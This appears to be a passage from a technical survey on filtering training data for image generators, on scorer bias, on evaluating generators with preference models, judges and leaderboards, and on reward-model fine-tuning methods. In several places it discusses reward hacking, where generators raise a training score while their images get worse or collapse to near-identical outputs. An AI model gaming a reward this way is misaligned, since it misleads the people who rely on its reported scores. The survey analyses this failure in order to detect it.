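A score cutoff can favor one group of images even when both groups have the same average. If groups A and B have normally distributed scores with a mean of 5.0 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5, a cutoff at 5.0 keeps half of each. A cutoff at 6.5 keeps 0.62% of A and 0.13% of B, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. One group's scores can vary less simply because its pictures resemble each other more.

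One remedy is to keep the highest-scoring share within each group, as Ma and colleagues did by category when they chose photographs for HPSv3. This removes the effect of the gap between groups, but someone has to choose the groups. It also assumes that each group has the same share of pictures worth keeping, which is wrong if one group contains more blurred or broken files.

Measuring how an aesthetic cutoff changes who and what appears in a real dataset requires counting groups before and after the cutoff. Aubin and colleagues used a vision-language model to examine about 5 million images from MONET. European and North American settings dominate, adults greatly outnumber children and old people, and medium skin tones are more common than either light or dark ones. The team attributes these patterns largely to the dataset's sources. They may be right, but it is impossible to tell from the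 finished dataset alone how much the aesthetic cutoff contributed.

### What the LAION predictor scores highly

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compares images that score above and below a cutoff on the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. MONET uses this predictor, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with it.

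LAION used the predictor to build a collection of about 1.2 billion images with English captions, all with scores of at least 4.5. About 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, score at least 6.5. Researchers often use this top group to fine-tune generators. Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words about identity and calculated each word's pointwise mutual information with the top group:

PMI = log [P(word and top group) / (P(word) × P(top group))]

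The value is zero when the word is as common in the top group as in the whole collection, positive when it is more common in the top group, and negative when it is less common.

"Woman" or "women" had the highest value of all the terms and appeared in 15,706 captions in the top group. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative values. "Gay" appeared in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were overrepresented, while those that mentioned Jews or Muslims were underrepresented. Words for Asian and African people had higher values than words for Latino, Caucasian or European people.

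Captions are only a rough guide to who appears in a picture, though. Taylor and colleagues note that writers often don't mention that someone is white. "White" is also a colour, so the 9,617 captions in the top group that contain it must include many that describe objects such as dresses and walls. "Latino" and its variants have the same value as "white", −0.95, but appear in only 26 captions. Every image in the comparison had already scored at least 4.5, so the analysis can't show whom that first cutoff removed. Pictures of women may also differ from pictures of men in lighting, setting or type of photography. The result shows which images a cut at 6.5 selects, but it doesn't establish that the predictor would score a man lower in an otherwise identical picture.

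The team also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Their labels are much better than web captions. The table gives some of the results.

| Collection | Images | Median score | Scores of 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met: European paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Met: photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
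| Met: Asian art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| Met: European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Met: Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Met: Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Met: Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |
| WikiArt: cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the 177.

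Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the pictures in WikiArt but 73% of those that score 6.5 or higher. Of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 meet this cutoff, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Salvador Dalí's 479.

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these scores, meaning that the predictor scores art according to white Western taste. The museum data only partly support this. Greek and Roman art is central to the Western tradition but has the lowest median score of any department, and European sculpture and decorative arts score almost the same as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The predictor seems to give flat, realistic pictures higher scores than photographs of objects, an explanation the team also considers. The team's suggestion that the score mostly measures photorealism fits the evidence better.

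The effect on a training set is similar under either explanation. If a culture's art consists largely of carved, woven or cast objects, the filter removes most pictures of it. A cutoff lower than 6.5 can do this too. In 15 of the museum's 19 departments, the median score is below 5.0, so more than half of the images would fail MONET's cutoff. More than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings would also fail it.

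### Who trained the LAION predictor

Taylor and colleagues also investigated how LAION made the predictor. They used its announcement, the code and data, a paper about one of the datasets, and a ten-minute video that doesn't appear in YouTube's search results. They found the video through a message in LAION's public chat.

In the video, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, says he built the predictor alone. He tried several designs for the small network on top of CLIP and chose simple linear layers because they worked best "just from visual inspection". He used three datasets and included each one once, because that suited his "subjective taste". He encouraged others to improve on his work and said he could no longer find some of his code. By January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

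About 60% of the 428,632 training images come from AVA, a collection of photographs from the English-language contest website DPChallenge. These photographs have an average of about 210 ratings each, given by the site's members between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% are AI-generated images from the SAC dataset, and the last 6% are images with logos and text from the web. Most images in these two datasets were scored by only one person. Fifty volunteers provided 87.4% of SAC's ratings, and 18 people rated all the logos. According to SAC's documentation, its raters are mostly Western AI enthusiasts whose taste leans towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

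The raters were also judging different things. DPChallenge's members rated photographs as entries in themed contests, while the other raters judged each image on its own. Schuhmann trained the predictor as though all of them had said how much they liked a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. *AVA: A Large-Scale Database for Aesthetic Visual Analysis* reports that photographs in contests with negative themes such as fear tend to get lower ratings. A frightening picture that did well in its contest can therefore have a lower average than an ordinary picture of a sunset. A predictor trained on these averages can learn to give images with an unpleasant mood lower scores, even though the voters were supposed to be judging photography.

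The AVA paper also found that unconventional photographs tended to divide the voters. The dataset includes the full distribution of votes for each image to preserve this information, but Schuhmann trained on the mean. A photograph that half the voters rated 9 and half rated 3 has the same mean as one that everybody rated 6.

These documents fit the results of the audit well, but they don't prove what caused them. For example, nobody has retrained the predictor without the contest photographs to see whether abstract art would score higher. Taylor and colleagues also go too far when they say that the predictor was designed to one man's taste. Schuhmann chose the design and the data, but the ratings for most of the training images came from about 54 million DPChallenge votes. His taste mattered most in deciding whose ratings to use and when the result looked good enough.

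### Filtering by the match between image and caption

For years the standard way to clean web data was to remove image-caption pairs with low CLIP similarity. Web captions usually come from alt text, the description a website supplies for people who can't see the image. Many sites leave it out, write something useless like "blank", or fill it with search terms.

In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues audited this method on DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text datasets. From a raw pool of 12.8 billion pairs, DataComp's creators kept the 30% with the highest similarity, which put the cutoff at 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another. LAION used a cutoff of 0.28 for the English part of its largest dataset, and reduced about 50 billion pairs in all languages to 5.86 billion, or about 12%.

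Hong and colleagues found that the filter removed data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured data about Western countries. Some groups that were already rare in the raw pool also had higher exclusion rates, so filtering made them rarer, which the researchers call exclusion amplification. Pictures from stock-photo sites and American and British news sites passed the filter much more often than average.

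CLIP's associations are a possible reason. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP labelled men as doctors more often than women. Suppose two photographs have the caption "a doctor at work", and the similarity is 0.29 for the one of a man and 0.27 for the one of a woman. A cutoff of 0.28 keeps only the photograph of the man, though both captions are correct. The creators of these datasets chose their cutoffs for good results on tasks such as image classification, which might not reveal that such images were lost.

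Current systems depend less on CLIP filtering because developers can replace a bad web caption and keep the picture. Song and colleagues generate four kinds of caption in both Chinese and English. Aubin and colleagues use four captioning models because a single model would give every prompt the same style. Developers who still check that captions match their pictures may use a vision-language judge instead of CLIP, as in *Intern Lumina U2*. Some teams also block sources that CLIP filtering favoured. Aubin and colleagues, for example, removed 2.42 million images from stock-photo sites.

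The old filter still affects new datasets, however, when developers build them from collections it has already filtered. About 46 million of MONET's images come from LAION's English data, which had already passed the CLIP cutoff of 0.28. Recaptioning these images doesn't recover the ones LAION removed in 2022.

### Whether filtering improves the generator

Aubin and colleagues tested their whole process by training two copies of a 4-billion-parameter generator, one on MONET and the other on an equally large random sample of the original 2.9 billion images. The copy trained on MONET did better on GenEval (a test of objects, counts, colours and positions), CLIPScore and an aesthetic score.

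MONET's results are good evidence for the process as a whole, but weak evidence for the aesthetic cutoff. MONET also has new captions, fewer duplicates and about 13% generated images, and any of these could explain the better results on GenEval and CLIPScore. The improvement in aesthetic score is partly circular, since the team had selected the training images for high aesthetic scores.

The *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, published in October 2026 by MOSI.AI and its academic partners, describes a test in which filtering did harm. The team took 1.18 billion images from ReLAION, a version of LAION's data with additional safety fixes, removed duplicates and wrote new captions. It trained one small generator on all of them and an identical one on the 513 million (43%) that passed an additional filter. Both trained for 1.6 million steps on 256×256-pixel images.

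The filtered version did worse on most measures. GenEval fell from 0.648 to 0.624, and OneIG, a broader test, fell from 0.436 to 0.348. DPG-Bench, another test of prompt following, stayed at 82.4. The largest change was in OneIG's score for rendering text, which fell from 0.52 to 0.12. OneIG averages five scores, so text rendering alone accounts for about 92% of its decline. This ability is important for a system meant to produce posters and infographics.

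The team also measured how closely the generated images matched a reference set of real images. The model trained on the filtered data did worse at all 32 checkpoints, but the team warns that this comparison may be unfair when the training sets differ. The team trained only one model on each dataset, and both were much smaller than the final MOSS-Image.

Most of the filter's criteria were simple rules that can be calculated directly from the image file. An image had to be at least 192 pixels on each side, with an aspect ratio between 0.33 and 3, an entropy of at least 4, a brightness between 0.1 and 0.9, and a saturation below 0.8. Two other criteria, which probably used learned models, required watermarks to cover less than 10% of the image and a "natural score" of at least 0.2. The filter used neither an aesthetic score nor a CLIP score, so the experiment can't show whether filtering by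 those scores helps or harms.

A filtering rule that seems harmless can remove a whole kind of picture. For example, a scanned page that is 95% white and 5% black has a brightness of 0.95, which is over the limit, and an entropy of about 0.29 bits, far below the minimum of 4. The page fails both rules, even though a generator could learn to draw letters from such images. This is only a likely explanation for the lost text rendering, because the team didn't test the rules one at a time.

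The MOSS-Image team dropped the additional filter. It still removed duplicates and AI-generated images, which reduced its collection from about 5 billion to 3 billion, and some of its sources had already filtered their images. It kept the remaining images and mentioned faults such as watermarks, blurred faces and compression marks in their captions. A generator can then learn which words go with a watermark, and users who don't want one can leave those words out. Developers could likewise add an aesthetic score to the caption instead of using it as a cutoff. The generator would still learn from the night ward and the abstract painting, and users could ask for them.

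## Using scores to compare image generators

A developer can easily compare two generators by their average scores, but a higher average can be much weaker evidence of a better generator than it seems.

### A comparison step by step

The developer first chooses a fixed set of prompts, none of which appeared in training. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), which describes a way to train generators on preferences, uses 500 prompts from each of three public collections. Using several collections matters because a generator can be good at portraits and bad at posters. In *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn against evaluating on only one slice of the data, such as one set of capabilities.

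The developer also fixes the seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise. If the two versions share a design, the same seed gives both the same noise, which removes some of the random variation. Much of it remains with only one image per prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that chance alone then moves the benchmark result by about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2 klein. Averaging four seeds per prompt cuts this to 0.6 and 1.2. Even then, the difference between two FLUX.2 models would have a standard error of about 1.7 points (√2 × 1.2), so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

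The next step is to score every image and, for each prompt, subtract the old version's score from the new version's. Suppose the new version scores 0.004 higher on average over 500 prompts, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error is then 0.03/√500 = 0.0013. The average difference is about three times the standard error, and its 95% interval runs from 0.0014 to 0.0066, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

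Subtracting within each prompt makes the test much more sensitive, because some prompts lead to high scores with any generator. If each version's scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, comparing the two averages without pairing gives a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/500) = 0.0032. The same lead of 0.004 would then be hard to distinguish from noise.

But a viewer may not notice this lead. If the differences follow a bell curve, the new version scores higher on only 55% of the prompts. With 10,000 prompts, a lead of 0.001 would be just as clear statistically, so a small standard error does not show whether the improvement matters.

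The last step in comparing generators is to ask people. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, three annotators ranked the outputs of the original generator and two trained versions for 100 prompts from each collection. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.71, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

### Scores without a common scale

Whether a score difference of 0.004 is large depends on the scorer. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues scored one set of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with several scorers. The averages were 0.277 from HPSv2, 0.340 from CLIP, 0.955 from ImageReward, 6.555 from the aesthetic predictor and 22.034 from PickScore. Because the images were the same, the differences between these averages reflect only how each scorer's output is scaled.

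For a preference model, the Bradley-Terry formula can convert the gap between two images' scores into the predicted share of people who will choose the higher-scoring image. If the scores are used unchanged, a gap of 0.004 gives 50.1%. Some models built on CLIP first multiply the similarity by about 100, which is why PickScore's values are near 22. The same gap in raw similarity then becomes 0.4, which gives 60%.

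Percentage changes in a preference model's scores are misleading because the model's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 9 to 12 is 33%, but the same rise is only 16% if 10 is added to every score. Averaging raw scores from several models is worse, because the model with the largest numbers determines the result. It is safer to report each model's scores separately, with the share of prompts on which each generator wins.

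### Why the training reward can't be the judge

A generator trained to raise a score will usually get a higher one, even if reward hacking has made its images worse.

Comparing image generators by a reward model's score can favor the worse one if it was trained with that reward model. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 as the reward. After 1,000 steps, the generator's HPSv3 score on new prompts had risen by 33%, but the share of the prompts' requirements that its images met had fallen by about 14%. Gemini 3 Flash, an independent judge, compared the trained generator with the original on 1,000 new prompts and preferred the trained one only 32.9% of the time.

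The team's human study supports this result, but less strongly. People compared both generators with a third one, which won 63.0% of comparisons against the HPSv3-trained version and 55.9% against the original. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that people would choose the original over the HPSv3-trained version about 57% of the time, compared with 67% for Gemini. However, when the team trained a different generator, FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv3, it performed about as well as before.

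Switching to a similar reward model for the evaluation is not enough, because preference models can share errors. Ban and colleagues also trained a generator on PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and a fourth reward model together, and it won only 38.2% of comparisons with the original. The same caution applies when a score was used to filter the training data or select the finished images.

A generator should therefore be evaluated by something that played no part in making it. Ma and colleagues did this when they tested HPSv3++, a successor to HPSv3. They trained one copy of the generator Qwen-Image with each reward model, then had 12 people compare the images for 100 prompts. The participants preferred the copy trained with HPSv3++ in 77.5% of comparisons. The training reward is still worth reporting as a check on the training, but it is not evidence of quality.

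### Leaderboards built from votes

Several websites rank generators by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees images from two unnamed generators and picks one. According to the survey by Wu and colleagues, the largest such site, LMArena (now called Arena), has collected millions of votes on more than 50 models. Alibaba's AI Arena uses more than 200 evaluators from different professions and reports a result only after a model has been in at least 10,000 comparisons.

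These sites turn votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, give the formula for the probability that generator i beats generator j:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Under the Elo model, generator i wins a vote against generator j with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)), where R_i and R_j are their ratings. A generator rated 100 points higher has a 64% chance of winning, and one rated 200 points higher has a 76% chance. This is the Bradley-Terry model with larger units, in which a gap of 1 becomes about 174 Elo points. A program chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

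*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists Arena scores from September 4, 2026. Nano Banana 2 scored 1261 ± 5, Seedream 5.0 Pro 1258 ± 4 and Hunyuan-Image 3.0 1151 ± 3. Nano Banana 2's three-point lead over Seedream predicts a win rate of 50.4% and is smaller than either model's margin of error, so it is weak evidence that Nano Banana 2 is better. Its 110-point lead over Hunyuan-Image is much larger than the margins of error, but Hunyuan-Image should still win about one comparison in three.

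A user's vote records their current opinion of an image made for their own request, whereas a reward model predicts such choices from other people's past choices between images from older generators. Some developers therefore report both. *Cosmos 3* (2026), for instance, reports HPSv3 scores for Nvidia's model and its fourth place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on May 28, 2026. The leaderboard entry included an agent system around the generator, so the rank applies to the combined system, not the generator alone.

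Votes are biased too. Mannering and colleagues ran a simulation in which attractive faces shifted a leaderboard. Voters may also miss small mismatches between an image and a long prompt. Arena-T2I Hard tests for these mismatches with 310 difficult prompts from Arena's users, averaging about 430 words. A language model breaks each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, and a vision-language judge answers them. If an object is missing, every question about it counts as failed, including questions about its colour.

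Arena rank is a rough guide to how faithfully a generator follows the prompt, with some large exceptions. Across the 11 systems on this test, the rank correlation with Arena is about 0.65. Recraft V4 was 29th on Arena but fourth on the test, while Hunyuan-Image 3.0 was 15th on Arena but tenth on the test. Ban and colleagues conclude in *Arena-T2I Hard* that a high Arena rank fails to predict faithfulness, which is too strong a claim given that correlation.

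Different groups of people can also rank the same two generators in opposite orders. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated images from 18 generators on a scale of 1 to 10, giving GPT Image 1 an overall score of 5.25 and Imagen 4.0 Ultra 4.72. Imagen led by 33 points in the Arena scores that Ban and colleagues reported alongside their test, so it should win about 55% of votes between the two. The professionals and the public saw different prompts and answered different questions, so both results can be right.

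### How often automatic judges agree with people

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tests scorers on images from newer generators than the older preference datasets used. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 image pairs, with prompts from five existing benchmarks. The generators range from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to GPT Image 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

The team first had nine vision-language models judge every pair in both orders, and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The team removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed or that had no clear winner, which left about half. It then tested whether each scorer picked the image that most annotators preferred.

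| Scorer | Kind | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Vision-language judge | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | Vision-language judge | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Vision-language judge | 64.1% |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2% |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6% |
| VQAScore | Alignment score | 58.3% |
| HPSv2 | Preference model | 54.7% |
| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0% |
| CLIPScore | Alignment score | 51.0% |

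Random guessing would get about 50%, so CLIPScore was nearly useless here. HPSv3 matched people's preferences on 76.9% of its own dataset's test pairs but only 60.2% of these. Hu and colleagues suggest that many preference models were trained on images from much older generators and don't transfer well to images from new ones.

Accuracy is also low partly because the first filter removed the easy pairs. The second filter removed pairs on which people disagreed, so the annotators' 95.3% agreement with each other is higher than it would be on ordinary pairs. Accuracy also varies with the source of the prompts. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, PickScore's accuracy on the same benchmark ranges from 53.8% to 67.2% across sources. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports that judges did worst on prompts from WISE, which tests world knowledge, with accuracies between 47% and 66%.

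When comparing generators, the most relevant measure is how often a scorer agrees with people on pairs of images from different generators. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of these pairs and on 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the rates were 71.0% and 59.1%. Scorers are therefore less reliable when a system uses them to choose among one generator's images, as in best-of-N sampling.

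A scorer that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank two generators correctly. Suppose people prefer generator A on 60% of prompts, and the scorer agrees with them 75% of the time, whichever generator they prefer. It will score A higher on 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of prompts. This understates A's lead, but 500 prompts are enough to detect it. With PickScore's agreement rate of 58.6%, a scorer would score A higher on only 51.7% of prompts, and detecting the lead would take more than 3,000 prompts.

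Using more prompts to compare two image generators only works if the reward model's errors are equally likely to favour either one. If the reward model scores generator A's bright colours higher than people would, extra prompts will make the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

A judge's agreement with people can also depend on whether it scores images separately or compares them directly. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 49.1% of image pairs when it scored each image separately, and 60.5% when it compared the two. They run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the images, and record a tie if the judge changes its choice. For image editing, their ranking of seven models had a correlation of 0.86 with LMArena's, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on published separate scores. However, those separate scores came from a different judge, GPT-4.1,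 and seven models is a small sample.

*DynT2I-Eval* (2026) also compares its automatic evaluators with people on 450 pairs and reports a correlation of about 0.70. Judges do much better on narrow questions, such as whether a hat is red, because it is easier to agree on these than on which picture is better. When Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 yes/no questions about images for Arena-T2I Hard, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer 93.0% of the time.

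### How metrics drift as generators improve

A scorer that initially agreed with people can become less accurate, even if it stays the same, because the images it scores change. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark drift in *GenEval 2*. They studied the widely used GenEval test, which uses an object detector trained on COCO photographs to find objects and CLIP to name their colours.

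The team collected 23,226 human judgements of images from eight generators. For six of those generators, the table compares the percentage of images that GenEval accepted with the percentage that people accepted.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
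| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were accurate to within about three points for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. This error changes the ranking, because Qwen-Image scores six points higher than Gemini on GenEval, while people rate Gemini slightly higher. Papers often claim progress based on gains of two or three points.

One cause is that the detector relies on objects looking as they do in COCO. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and the detector missed a well-drawn table that a newer generator had shown differently. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked as incorrect and judged 190 (84%) correct. The audit covered only these failures, so it doesn't measure how many incorrect images GenEval had passed.

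Replacing the detector with a vision-language model helps, but the scores still become less reliable for newer generators. Kamath and colleagues calculated VQAScore with three generations of Qwen's vision-language model. Each version's scores agreed well with human judgments of generators released before it, but less well with judgments of later ones.

Their alternative, Soft-TIFA, uses a separate question for each object, attribute, count and relation, then combines the probabilities of the correct answers with a geometric mean. If four answers have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.70, so one clear failure lowers the score more. In the team's test, a correct image outscored an incorrect one 94.5% of the time with Soft-TIFA and 92.4% with VQAScore. Soft-TIFA also drifted less, perhaps because simple questions depend less on the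 overall look of an image.

Its scores are still not percentages of correct images. Gemini's images averaged 44.6 on the new test, but people found only 31.0% of them fully correct. A developer who adopts any such metric should have people check a sample of images from each new generator.

### Alignment scores and detailed images

Better generators tend to add details that the prompt didn't mention, and Ba and colleagues reported at ICCV 2025 that this can lower an alignment score. They generated images from short prompts, had a language model expand the prompts, and generated richer images from the expanded versions. They then scored both sets against the short prompts.

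For the richer images, the CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326, BLIP's matching score from 0.831 to 0.757, and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914. The aesthetic predictor's score, which doesn't depend on the prompt, rose from 6.555 to 6.780.

Ba and colleagues explain the drop with an approximation. If I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) the information in the image and I(v; t) the information they share, then

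CLIP score ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

Suppose the text contains 10 units of information. A plain image with 16 units, 8 of them shared with the text, scores 8/√160 = 0.63. A richer image with 36 units, 9 of them shared, scores 9/√360 = 0.47. The richer image shows more of what the user asked for but scores lower because the extra detail increases the denominator.

The effect was much weaker in the other preference models. PickScore fell only from 22.034 to 22.012 and HPSv2 from 0.277 to 0.276. It is unclear how often the lower scores are mistakes, because Ba and colleagues always labelled the image from the expanded prompt as better, without asking people to compare it with the plain one. Someone who asks for "a doctor working at the hospital" may like a detailed ward in the background, unless they want a simple icon. An alignment score can therefore wrongly penalise a better generator for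 its richer pictures or correctly penalise one that adds too much, and the average doesn't show which happened.

### What each score can establish

The table assumes that the score played no part in making either generator and that the lead is larger than chance would explain.

| Score | What a lead can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | The images are closer to what its annotators chose | That today's users agree, or that the generator follows long prompts |
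| Alignment score | The images match the prompts better, if people have recently confirmed the scorer on similar generators | That they look better, or that a lower-scoring image has missed something |
| Aesthetic predictor | The images look more like those its raters liked | Anything about the prompt |
| Vision-language judge comparing images | A likely order for generators that clearly differ | The order of close rivals, or of generators whose style the judge favours |
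| Rubric of yes/no questions | Which requirements each generator misses | Whether people like the result |
| Public votes | How often voters choose one generator over another for their own prompts | Why they chose it, or whether it would suit the voters who chose the other |

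## Training a generator to raise its score

Besides comparing generators, developers can use scores to adjust a generator's weights so that it makes high-scoring images without further help from the reward model. They usually do this after training the generator on filtered images.

The aim is to find weights θ that maximise the average score

J(θ) = E[R(I, p)]

over training prompts p and the images I that the generator makes for them. The difficulty is that the reward model scores only the finished image, while the generator makes that image in dozens of steps. A score of 0.34 doesn't show which steps were good or what the network should have predicted instead.

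### Fine-tuning on the best images

The simplest method is to use the reward model to select training data. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) generates K images for each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one, and trains the generator on the kept images in the ordinary way. It then repeats the process with the improved generator until the scores stop rising. This applies best-of-N selection during training, so the generator learns to produce in one attempt what previously took K attempts.

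RAFT needs only a ranking from the reward model, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. Generating, scoring and training are separate steps, so a developer can load one model at a time, whereas PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, typically needed four in memory at once. People can also inspect the selected images before training starts, which Dong and colleagues present as a protection against reward hacking.

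Ranking images by score ignores how much the scores differ. Suppose the generator draws smiling and tired doctors equally often, and the reward model always scores the smiling ones slightly higher. If only the highest-scoring of four images per prompt is kept (K = 4), a tired doctor is kept only when all four images show one, so 94% of the kept images show a smiling doctor. If the generator learns that share exactly, a tired doctor is kept for only one prompt in 65,536 in the next round.

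Reward-weighted regression trains on every image, weighting each in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the image's score and β sets how strongly the score counts. Early versions used a fixed set of images from the original generator. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins et al., 2023) reports that this often produced over-saturated or unrealistic pictures, and suggests the fixed set as the likely cause.

### Treating each denoising step as a decision

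Reinforcement learning algorithms usually need to know the probability of the model's output so that they can raise or lower it. This probability is impractical to calculate for a diffusion model, because many different paths through the noise can lead to the same image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a method that avoids the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision.

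In the sampler they used, the network predicts a mean for the next latent and the program adds a little random noise. The next latent therefore follows a bell curve, and its probability is easy to calculate. If x_t is the latent with t steps remaining, the direction in which to change the weights is

∇J = E[R(I, p) × Σ ∇ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, p)]

where the sum runs over all the steps. Suppose the network predicted a mean of 0.85 for one number in the latent, and the noise took it to 1.0. If the image then scored well, training moves the prediction towards 1.0.

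The reward can be any program that returns a number. Black and colleagues trained a generator to make images that compress to small JPEG files, a goal that could not be expressed in a prompt. They also had a vision-language model describe each image, and used the similarity between the description and the prompt as the reward. Their method, DDPO, raised scores more than reward-weighted regression did, even when the regression was run for several rounds.

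In DPOK, a similar method from the same month, Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on ImageReward's scores and added a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Both methods train slowly because they rely on trial and error to find which random changes raise the score.

### Following the reward model's gradient

A reward model is usually a neural network, so calculus can show how its score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The chain rule extends this back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights:

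∂R/∂θ = ∂R/∂I × ∂I/∂θ

DDPO uses only the images' scores. The reward model's gradient also indicates which parts of an image to change, for example by brightening or sharpening them, to raise its score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports that DRaFT, which trains the generator with this gradient, raised LAION aesthetic scores more than 200 times as fast as DDPO.

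The calculation takes a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of every network call, and the sampler used by Clark and colleagues had 50 steps. They stored only the latent at each step and recalculated the rest when needed. They also froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. At rank 32, a typical setting, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers for a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix, instead of about a million.

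Their most effective way to reduce computation was to calculate the gradient through only the last K sampling steps. This also improved learning, since gradients can grow out of control over a long chain of steps, and K = 1 gave the most improvement for the computation used. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published with ImageReward, stops at a random late step, uses the network to estimate the clean image and scores that estimate. AlignProp, another method from 2023, also sends the reward's gradient back through the sampler. Late steps mostly determine detail, so a gradient that relies on them carries little information about how to improve the layout.

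The reward must also be differentiable. A count of correct answers from a vision-language judge doesn't qualify, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves the count the same. The gradient points toward whatever change raises the score fastest, whether or not a viewer would consider it an improvement. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to make adversarial examples, images designed to fool a classifier.

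When Clark and colleagues trained on prompts naming 45 common animals, the images improved at first and then became nearly identical. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* cites a hypothesis that direct access to gradients makes reward hacking more likely. This is plausible, but methods without this access fail too. LoRA is useful here because a developer can scale down the added matrices after training to get a generator partway between the original and the trained one.

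### Comparing images within a group

Since 2025, much of the research has used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm developed for training language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (2025) adapted it to image generators in the same month. *DanceGRPO* covers diffusion and flow models, and its rewards include HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth since then, with versions for video, speech and 3D objects.

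The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores them all. The program then calculates each image's advantage:

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four pictures of the doctor score 0.30, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.34. The mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.019.

| Image | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
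| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.29 | −0.02 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 0.34 | +0.03 | 1.6 |

Training makes the steps that led to image 4 more likely and those that led to images 1 and 3 less likely. Image 2 has no effect. Subtracting the mean suits preference models because their scores are comparable only within a prompt. The mean also replaces the critic, an extra network that PPO needs to predict the expected score.

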